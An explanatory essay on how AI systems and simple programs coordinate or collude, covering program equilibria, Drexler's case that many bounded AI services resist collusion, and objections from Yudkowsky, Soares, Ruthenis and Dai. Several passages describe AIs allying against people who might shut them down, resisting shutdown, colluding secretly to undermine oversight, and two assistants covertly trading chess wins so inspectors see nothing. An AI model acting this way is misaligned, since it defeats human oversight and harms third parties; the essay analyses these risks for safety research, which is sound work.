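Two sellers whose programs can't read each other's code should both charge the low price and earn 6. If the programs can read each other's code, both sellers can submit CliqueBot, which charges the high price only against a copy of itself, and earn 10 each. A seller who submits anything else faces the low price and earns at most 6, so neither has a reason to switch. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the program to a 1984 paper by McAfee.

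Tennenholtz also showed that the outcomes players can reach in this way are those that give each player at least as much as that player could guarantee alone. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) notes that players can sustain the same outcomes by meeting repeatedly. Reading each other's code can therefore replace repeated play. It would not help two chess programs, because the only such outcome in a two-player zero-sum game is the one they would expect anyway. But it could help other narrow programs. The paper gives the example of smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, which are programs that can inspect one another.

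CliqueBot is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two CliqueBots will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. A more flexible program could run the other's code to see what it does. But if both do this, each waits for the other and neither finishes. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) suggests counting a program that never finishes as having defected.

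*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* describes a simple way to keep two programs from simulating each other forever. With a small probability, say 5 per cent, the program cooperates without simulating anything. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average. It always ends with cooperation, which each program in the chain then copies. A seller who always charged the low price against this program would earn 15 on 5 per cent of days and 6 on the rest, an average of 6.45, which is less than the 10 earned by cooperating. With three players, however, each simulation can start two more, and the number may grow without limit.

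A third design, FairBot, cooperates if it can find a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate rather than wait for each other, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The theorem is that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" is provable, each FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The statement is therefore provable by Löb's theorem, so both FairBots cooperate. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* extends this result to programs with limited computing resources.

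These methods suit short programs better than neural networks, whose millions of weights are hard to interpret. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models to read the other side's code and predict what it will do, without requiring a proof. This is more practical but loses the guarantee that a proof would provide.

### How little intelligence this takes

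CliqueBot can be written in one line of code, and some organisms coordinate without a brain. The bacterium *Vibrio fischeri* lives in the light organ of the Hawaiian bobtail squid. The squid feeds the bacteria and uses their light to hide its silhouette from predators below. Producing light uses energy, and a single cell's glow would be too faint to be useful.

Each bacterium releases a signal molecule, which drifts away when there are few cells. When there are many, it builds up, enters the cells and switches on the genes for producing light and for making more of the signal. Biologists call this quorum sensing. Kenneth Nealson, Terry Platt and Woodland Hastings reported in 1970 that bacteria begin to glow earlier in liquid from an older, denser culture. This passes the rough test for coordination, since changing the signals left by other cells changes what a cell does.

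Bacteria coordinate without representing the benefit or expecting anything of their neighbours. Natural selection has favoured cells that glow in a crowd, and common descent has given them the same signal and roughly the same threshold. Evolution produced their coordination, as training did for the pricing programs. Cheats can exploit this arrangement. Stephen Diggle and colleagues showed in 2007 that in another species, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, mutants that ignored the signal could spread by living off enzymes that the other cells produced.

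Dafoe and colleagues name four abilities that help agents cooperate: understanding others, communicating, making commitments and building institutions, such as norms and legal systems. These overlap only partly with the five requirements.

| Requirement | A simple case that meets it | Closest ability in Dafoe and colleagues' list |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome better for all | Two robots in a corridor | None |
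| An objective that registers it | A pricing program's profit | None |
| Inputs and outputs that connect the systems | A bacterium's signal molecule | Understanding, communication |
| A way to settle on one plan | A robot built to keep right | Communication, institutions |
| A reason to rely on the others | CliqueBot | Commitment, institutions |

The first two rows have no counterpart because they describe the situation and the scoring, which an agent's abilities don't determine. Dafoe and colleagues discuss common and conflicting interests separately, under "cooperative opportunities". Greater intelligence matters more when nobody has set up the coordination in advance. The July agents had to work out for themselves what the bacteria had already acquired through evolution.

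### When coordination counts as collusion

Dafoe and colleagues also warn that agents can use cooperative skills to exclude others. Collusion has the same five requirements as any other coordination, plus an outsider who is harmed. Researchers define it differently. Hammond and colleagues use the word for any undesirable cooperation. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) classifies each agent's action as either self-interested and collusive or socially beneficial, and looks for subgroups that collude. That requires judging what benefits society, while the economic definition requires only that someone outside the group is worse off.

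Rose and colleagues focus mainly on secret collusion, in which agents covertly steer outcomes, suppress information or undermine oversight. The pricing programs don't fit, because they have no means of hiding anything. Collusion can leave few traces in what agents write. In one test environment where nobody had told the agents to collude, they put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

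### Whether two chess programs share the aim of playing

Two people playing chess are opponents, but they are also playing a game together. Perhaps two chess programs in a match likewise share the aim of playing a game, even though each is trying to win.

The philosopher Michael Bratman has proposed conditions for a shared intention that goes beyond reacting to one another. His paper *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* uses the example of two people travelling to Boston. Each intends that they travel together, and that the other's intention help bring this about, which rules out throwing the other into the trunk of a car. Each also intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other along the way. Each intention lasts only as long as the other's does, and all this is more or less out in the open.

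| Bratman's condition | Two people playing chess | Stockfish playing Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Each intends that they do it together | Each intends that they play a game | Neither has an input that represents a match |
| Each intends it to happen partly through the other's intention | Each wants a willing opponent | Each would play the same way against a recording |
| Each intends that their plans fit together | They plan to take turns and follow the rules | The match software passes moves back and forth |
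| Each intention depends on the other's | If one leaves, the other stops | If one crashes, the other is unaffected |
| The intentions are out in the open | Both know why they are there | Neither receives information about the other's plans |

The third row is awkward even for people, because each player's plan for winning requires the other's to fail. Ludwig reports that Bratman uses chess to show that people can share an intention even if their plans don't fit together at every level. Ludwig replies that the players' plans for winning conflict, but their plans for playing a game fit together. Blomberg (2021), in *Intentional cooperation and acting as part of a single body*, likewise counts chess and boxing as joint intentional actions, but not as cooperative ones. So competition doesn't prevent human chess players from sharing an aim.

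Game-playing programs fail Bratman's conditions, but he offers them as sufficient, not necessary, so this doesn't quite settle whether the programs can share an aim. Blomberg notes that young children seem to act together before they can form intentions about other people's intentions. But Stockfish receives the same position and time limit whether it is playing a match or helping someone analyse a game at home, so it can't have the aim of playing with an opponent in only one of those cases. The match organisers have that aim, and the match software carries it out by starting the programs, passing on their moves and recording the result.

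A second account comes from research on artificial agents. In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) compare ordinary traffic, which is coordinated but involves no teamwork, with a convoy in which driver A leads driver B until B knows the way home. They argue that a convoy requires more than each driver intending to do his part as long as the other does. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on. Even if A would never do this, B can't be sure of that and may be afraid to stop.

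Levesque and colleagues therefore define a joint commitment to a goal by what happens when one member learns something the other doesn't. At the start, both believe that they haven't reached the goal and know that both want it. If one of them privately learns that they have reached it or never can, that member must make sure the other knows before dropping out. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, use the same convoy to argue that a team acts more like a single agent. The theory assumes that members can always update one another, which the two generals could not do. It does allow a commitment to lapse on an agreed date.

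When the chess program Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports this to the match software, not to an opposing program such as Leela. Tournament software often ends a game early once both programs' evaluations have shown the same side far ahead for several moves. The evaluations then agree about the result, but neither program receives any input that would reveal the agreement.

The copies of OpenAI Five had a shared aim in the simpler sense that the same outcome rewarded them all. The July agents came closer to a joint commitment, as when some passed on their notes before their runs ended. But systems can work toward one result without either kind of shared aim. Salomone-Sehr's *Cooperation* describes an assembly-line worker who cooperates with coworkers but doesn't care about the firm's profits or know what his work contributes to the product. Staggered shifts may increase the firm's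 profits even if nobody working them intends that. The workers only have to do their own jobs, provided that someone has designed the jobs to fit together.

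## Whether many specialised systems would stay separate

A chess program, a pricing program and a translation program can run on the same computer today without interacting. Researchers disagree about whether they would stay separate if all three became far more capable than people. Eric Drexler, a nanotechnology pioneer who later turned to AI, argues that people could keep such systems from cooperating. His critics expect that very capable systems would find a way to cooperate, or that somebody will build a general agent that makes the question irrelevant.

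### Services in place of one agent

Most early writing about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, described a single agent with long-term aims. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that advanced AI could instead be many services, each with a bounded task. A bounded task has a limited subject and an end, such as translating a sentence or designing a bridge within a budget. Some services would develop new ones, so together they could eventually do anything a general agent could.

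Drexler's main example is translation. A perfect translator would need extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but would use it only to turn one text into another. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Drexler's report adds that nobody could use a service for running presidential campaigns to design a rocket, just as nobody can use Photoshop as a spreadsheet.

Around 1990 the AI researcher Marvin Minsky raised an argument with Drexler much like Omohundro's. He pointed out that a goal as narrow as playing the best possible chess could lead a system to turn every available resource into chess-playing machinery. Drexler replies that this danger comes from goals that extend indefinitely into the future. A chess service with one minute to choose a move could not take over a data centre in that time, and any seconds it spent planning to do so would make its move worse. More training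 would therefore tend to remove such plans.

A simple objective can still be unbounded. Drexler gives the example of a learning system with internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet that share prices will fall and then crash a power grid.

He expects the services to collectively acquire resources and improve over time, much as an economy does, without any of them planning for the whole. He thinks the collection would still have no will of its own, just as an ecosystem has none.

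### Conditions that make collusion fragile

People who can't judge a very capable system's answers could ask other systems to check them. The usual objection is that the systems would collude to deceive everyone. Drexler answered this in his 2019 report, expanded the answer in 2022, and restated it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. His answer allows that each system may be far more capable than people and may have aims that people would not want.

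His argument starts from the fact that developers control what information a digital system receives. They can assign some systems to propose answers and others to find faults, and can arrange the work so that a single honest critic would expose a deception. A system that wanted to deceive people would then have to rely on many other systems with different aims and knowledge, which it can't contact freely. The more capable it is, the better it should understand that the deception is likely to fail.

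Drexler lists six conditions that affect how easily systems can collude.

| | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| If one system refuses | The others can succeed without it | The plan fails |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives |
| Communication | Any system can contact any other | Only a few restricted channels |
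| Decisions | Repeated and visible | Made once and mostly hidden |
| Knowledge of the situation | Everyone knows it, and knows that the others do | Each system lacks important facts |

He thinks developers would often want what is in the right-hand column anyway. For example, different systems produce a wider range of proposals, and a fixed model with no memory of earlier problems gives more stable results.

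The second and third rows depend on each other. Suppose each critic has a 10 per cent chance of reporting a deception, and one report is enough to stop it. If the critics decide independently, the deception gets past ten of them about 35 per cent of the time and past fifty about 0.5 per cent of the time. If the critics are copies that always make the same decision, it gets past any number of them 90 per cent of the time. Drexler accepts that several copies may have to count as one source of information.

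Experiments with simple programs support some of his list. Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs gained less from collusion when there were more sellers, and almost nothing when they could not remember earlier prices. Hanabi programs from separate training runs failed to interpret each other's hints. But having many systems does little to prevent coordination if they are similar and can communicate, as hundreds of agents showed when they worked together in July 2026.

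### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky asked Drexler to imagine twenty systems, much smarter than people, that would all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another. He thought it hubris to expect that people could prevent them from cooperating. For instance, each system might simulate a range of systems that the others could be, and cooperate if enough of the simulated systems would cooperate in return. If that method failed, they might find one that people had not thought of.

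The systems would not need similar aims to cooperate. Suppose two AIs with unrelated aims each value their own control of the world at 1 and any other outcome at 0. If they work together against the people who might switch them off, each has an even chance of ending up in control, which is worth 0.5. If they don't, people switch both off, which is worth 0. Yudkowsky accepted that two AIs with exactly opposite aims, like opponents in chess, might have a reason to betray each other, but he thought current training methods were far too imprecise to produce such a pair.

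This objection assumes that each system cares about what happens outside its task. A translation program whose objective ends with the current sentence has nothing to gain from an alliance, however intelligent it is. Each system would also need ways to act on a joint plan, and Drexler's restrictions would remove many of them.

Drexler replied that dismissing a promising approach "calls for something like a theorem", not general remarks about smart entities. He had claimed only that some arrangements of AI systems would prevent collusion, so showing that other arrangements fail would not refute that claim. He also objected to treating intelligence as a thing with a mind of its own when it could be a property of systems that perform tasks.

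Drexler is right about the logic, but his standard favours his own side too much. People deciding whether to rely on a group of AIs need to know how likely that group is to collude, and a company might not build the safest arrangement even if one exists. Yudkowsky offered no proof and did not think one was likely. He conceded that fairly weak general systems might fail to cooperate, but asked what anyone could do with them before stronger systems arrived six months later. Drexler answered that systems with bounded tasks could help people design and build defences in advance.

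Yudkowsky also thought that a narrow focus would make an AI safer. He compared a group of systems that watched one another for deception, and so would have to understand it, with a single system that thought only about one engineering problem and had an alarm that went off if it began to think about minds. He preferred the single system, which he guessed would be much safer, although he still expected it to end in disaster.

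### When an AI can only give hints

The designer of the open agency architecture, a plan for dividing powerful AI into separate parts, finds Drexler convincing about large, carefully designed groups of AI systems. But he agrees with Yudkowsky that two unconstrained systems, such as a pair of AIs debating before a human judge, would almost certainly collude if they became capable enough.

Debaters could collude even though only one of them can win, because a general model may have aims that the debate's scoring leaves out. If both aim to keep running after the debate, they may be able to make a bargain that benefits both, just as two chess players can trade wins if the tournament scoring allows it.

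The open agency architecture would give some of its most capable AIs an even smaller role, in which they only supply hints to a conventional search program. If the program were looking for the shortest delivery route, for example, an AI could suggest which routes to try first, but the program would measure the routes itself and stop only when it had proved that no shorter one exists. A bad hint would slow the search without making its answer wrong. Similarly, a basic alpha-beta chess search to a fixed depth takes longer if it examines bad moves first but arrives at the same score.

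An AI that can only give hints has hardly any way to coordinate with others or gain power. It could still delay an answer, which might matter in an emergency, but it could not replace it with a false one.

### Too weak or too general

Soares raised a different objection in 2022. He expected that services with separate tasks would either lack the core of intelligence and be too weak to matter, or include one with enough general intelligence to bring back the whole problem of controlling it. He thought Drexler was trying to avoid that problem rather than solve it.

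Drexler answered that Soares had confused the services model with the argument about collusion, which sets no limit on how intelligent the systems are. His reply defends the argument about collusion but leaves open whether bounded services could do everything people want from a general agent.

Slate Star Codex's review of Drexler gives planning a defence against nuclear attack as a hard case for specialised systems. A system would have few past examples to learn from, so it would need something like common sense. Drexler accepts that a service may need such broad knowledge but denies that it therefore has to be an agent. The reviewer was not sure Drexler was right, and suspected that training might produce agents more easily than services.

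Combining services can also produce an agent, even if each has a bounded task. Suppose one service spends an hour writing a plan to make a company profitable, and another carries out the next step of any plan it receives. A programmer could write a short loop that calls the two in turn, asking for a new plan whenever a step fails, until the company makes a profit. The combined system would steer around many obstacles toward a distant outcome, which is Soares's test for wanting something. The programmer would have coordinated the two services, rather than the services doing so themselves.

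### Alliances between AIs with different aims

Some people hope to control powerful AIs by playing them off against one another. Thane Ruthenis, in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, argues that this would fail even if the AIs disliked one another's aims. He mentions three common explanations of how they might cooperate. They might read one another's code, hide messages in ordinary text, or reason so similarly that each could predict the others. He finds all three plausible but thinks a simpler explanation is enough: the AIs could negotiate with one another much faster than with people.

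He compares the situation to a tribe whose land two rival colonial powers want. The tribe secretly offers to help one power against the other. Before that power replies, it meets its rival several times to discuss borders and trade. The rival learns of the tribe's offer and makes the first power a better one. The two powers then divide the land, although each hates the other more than it hates the tribe.

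A reader replied that some AIs might be partly aligned with human interests and side with people. That seems possible, but it would not fix a plan that relied only on the AIs' dislike of one another. The comparison with the colonial powers, which wanted land and met often, works much less well for narrow systems. Stockfish, for example, has no goals outside chess and cannot confer with other systems.

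AIs might also become one system instead of forming an alliance. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared them to two companies that could both gain by cooperating. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they may miss good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to ensure that managers and employees serve the company's interests rather than their own. Dai thought merging might suit AIs better than it suits companies, because two AIs could create a third to pursue a combination of their aims.

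One way to combine the aims is a weighted average:

merged score = w × A's score + (1 − w) × B's score

Suppose that A and B can carry out only one of three projects and that w is 1/2.

| Project | A's score | B's score | Merged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's favourite | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B's favourite | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| A compromise | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If A and B fought for control with even odds, each would score 5 on average. The merged AI would choose the compromise, which gives each 7.

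The same formula shows why two chess programs would gain nothing from merging. B's score for any result is the negative of A's, so with equal weights the merged score is always zero, and the new program would have no reason to prefer one move to another. With unequal weights, it would play for the side with more weight.

In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai questioned an idea from the economist Robin Hanson, who had hoped that AIs would keep the peace among themselves through laws that also protected people's property. Dai pointed out that AIs that can merge would not need such laws. He also warned that an AI that lets people shut it down might be unable to merge with one that doesn't, and so might lose out to AIs without that restriction.

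Nobody has yet shown two AIs merging in this way. Today's models don't contain a written list of scores to average, and each AI would have to check that the new one had the agreed aims. If AIs gain this ability, they may gain it gradually, which would give people some warning.

### What has happened since 2019

Developers have brought many specialised tasks together by training single models to do them all. For example, companies replaced many of the older translation programs with general-purpose models, without any coordination among the programs themselves.

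Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and that language models had made general agents easier to build than he had thought. He still expects AI to divide into roles. In a June 2025 essay in *AI Prospects*, he described being a generalist as just one more specialised role.

Clark (2026), in *My agents are working. Are yours?*, credits Drexler with foreseeing that people would first encounter powerful AI as a collection of interacting services, not as one independent agent. This fairly describes how people use AI, since a company may run one assistant to handle customer complaints and another to check software. But both may be copies of the same model. Copies that propose a plan, criticise it and carry it out have separate jobs but the same training, so they lack the diversity that Drexler's argument against collusion requires.

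Narrow programs are still in use. General-purpose agents call them as tools to do exact calculations, plan delivery routes or find strong chess moves.

### A language model with a chess engine

Suppose someone asks a language-model assistant for help with chess. The assistant sends the position to Stockfish in a standard notation, with a one-second time limit. Stockfish returns a move and a score, and the assistant decides what to do with them.

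| What the user wants | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| To win a game whose rules permit computer help | Passes on Stockfish's move |
| To practise against a player of similar strength | Plays a somewhat weaker move |
| To let a child win | Has Stockfish score several moves, then plays a bad one |
| To check whether an opponent cheated | Compares the opponent's moves with Stockfish's |

Stockfish looks for strong moves in every case, and none of its inputs indicates what the user wants. The third case shows this most clearly, because the assistant is trying to lose and uses a program that maximises its chance of winning. Stockfish searches according to its own objective, and the assistant then uses the result to pursue the aim the user gave it.

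The assistant and Stockfish pass the rough test for coordination in a weak sense. Stockfish's move depends on the position the assistant sends, and the assistant's next action depends on that move. A pocket calculator and its user pass in the same way. Only the assistant fits the answers into a plan, so Stockfish takes part in that plan much as a calculator takes part in filling in a tax return.

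They also respond differently to obstacles. If someone closes Stockfish, it does nothing, but an assistant with access to the computer could restart it or install another chess program. By Soares's test, the assistant, not Stockfish, wants to win or wants the child to win.

One could instead treat the assistant and Stockfish as a single player, much as AlphaZero's network and search combine to choose a move. Together they play far better than the assistant could alone, and they can pursue aims that Stockfish could not. The aim would then belong to the combined player, and Stockfish would still be a component of that player rather than a partner sharing the aim.

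General agents can, however, use narrow programs to collude. In the earlier example of a tournament where a win is worth 3 points and a draw 1, two copies of AlphaZero could not agree to trade wins. Two assistants that each use Stockfish could, because they could read the points table, exchange messages and remember their agreement. One would play Stockfish's best moves in the first game, then use Stockfish's scores in the second to choose a way to lose that didn't look deliberate. The assistant that loses first would still need a reason to trust the other, such as the prospect of meeting again in later tournaments. If both kept the agreement, they would gain and the other players would be worse off. An organiser who inspected the two copies of Stockfish would find no change in either.
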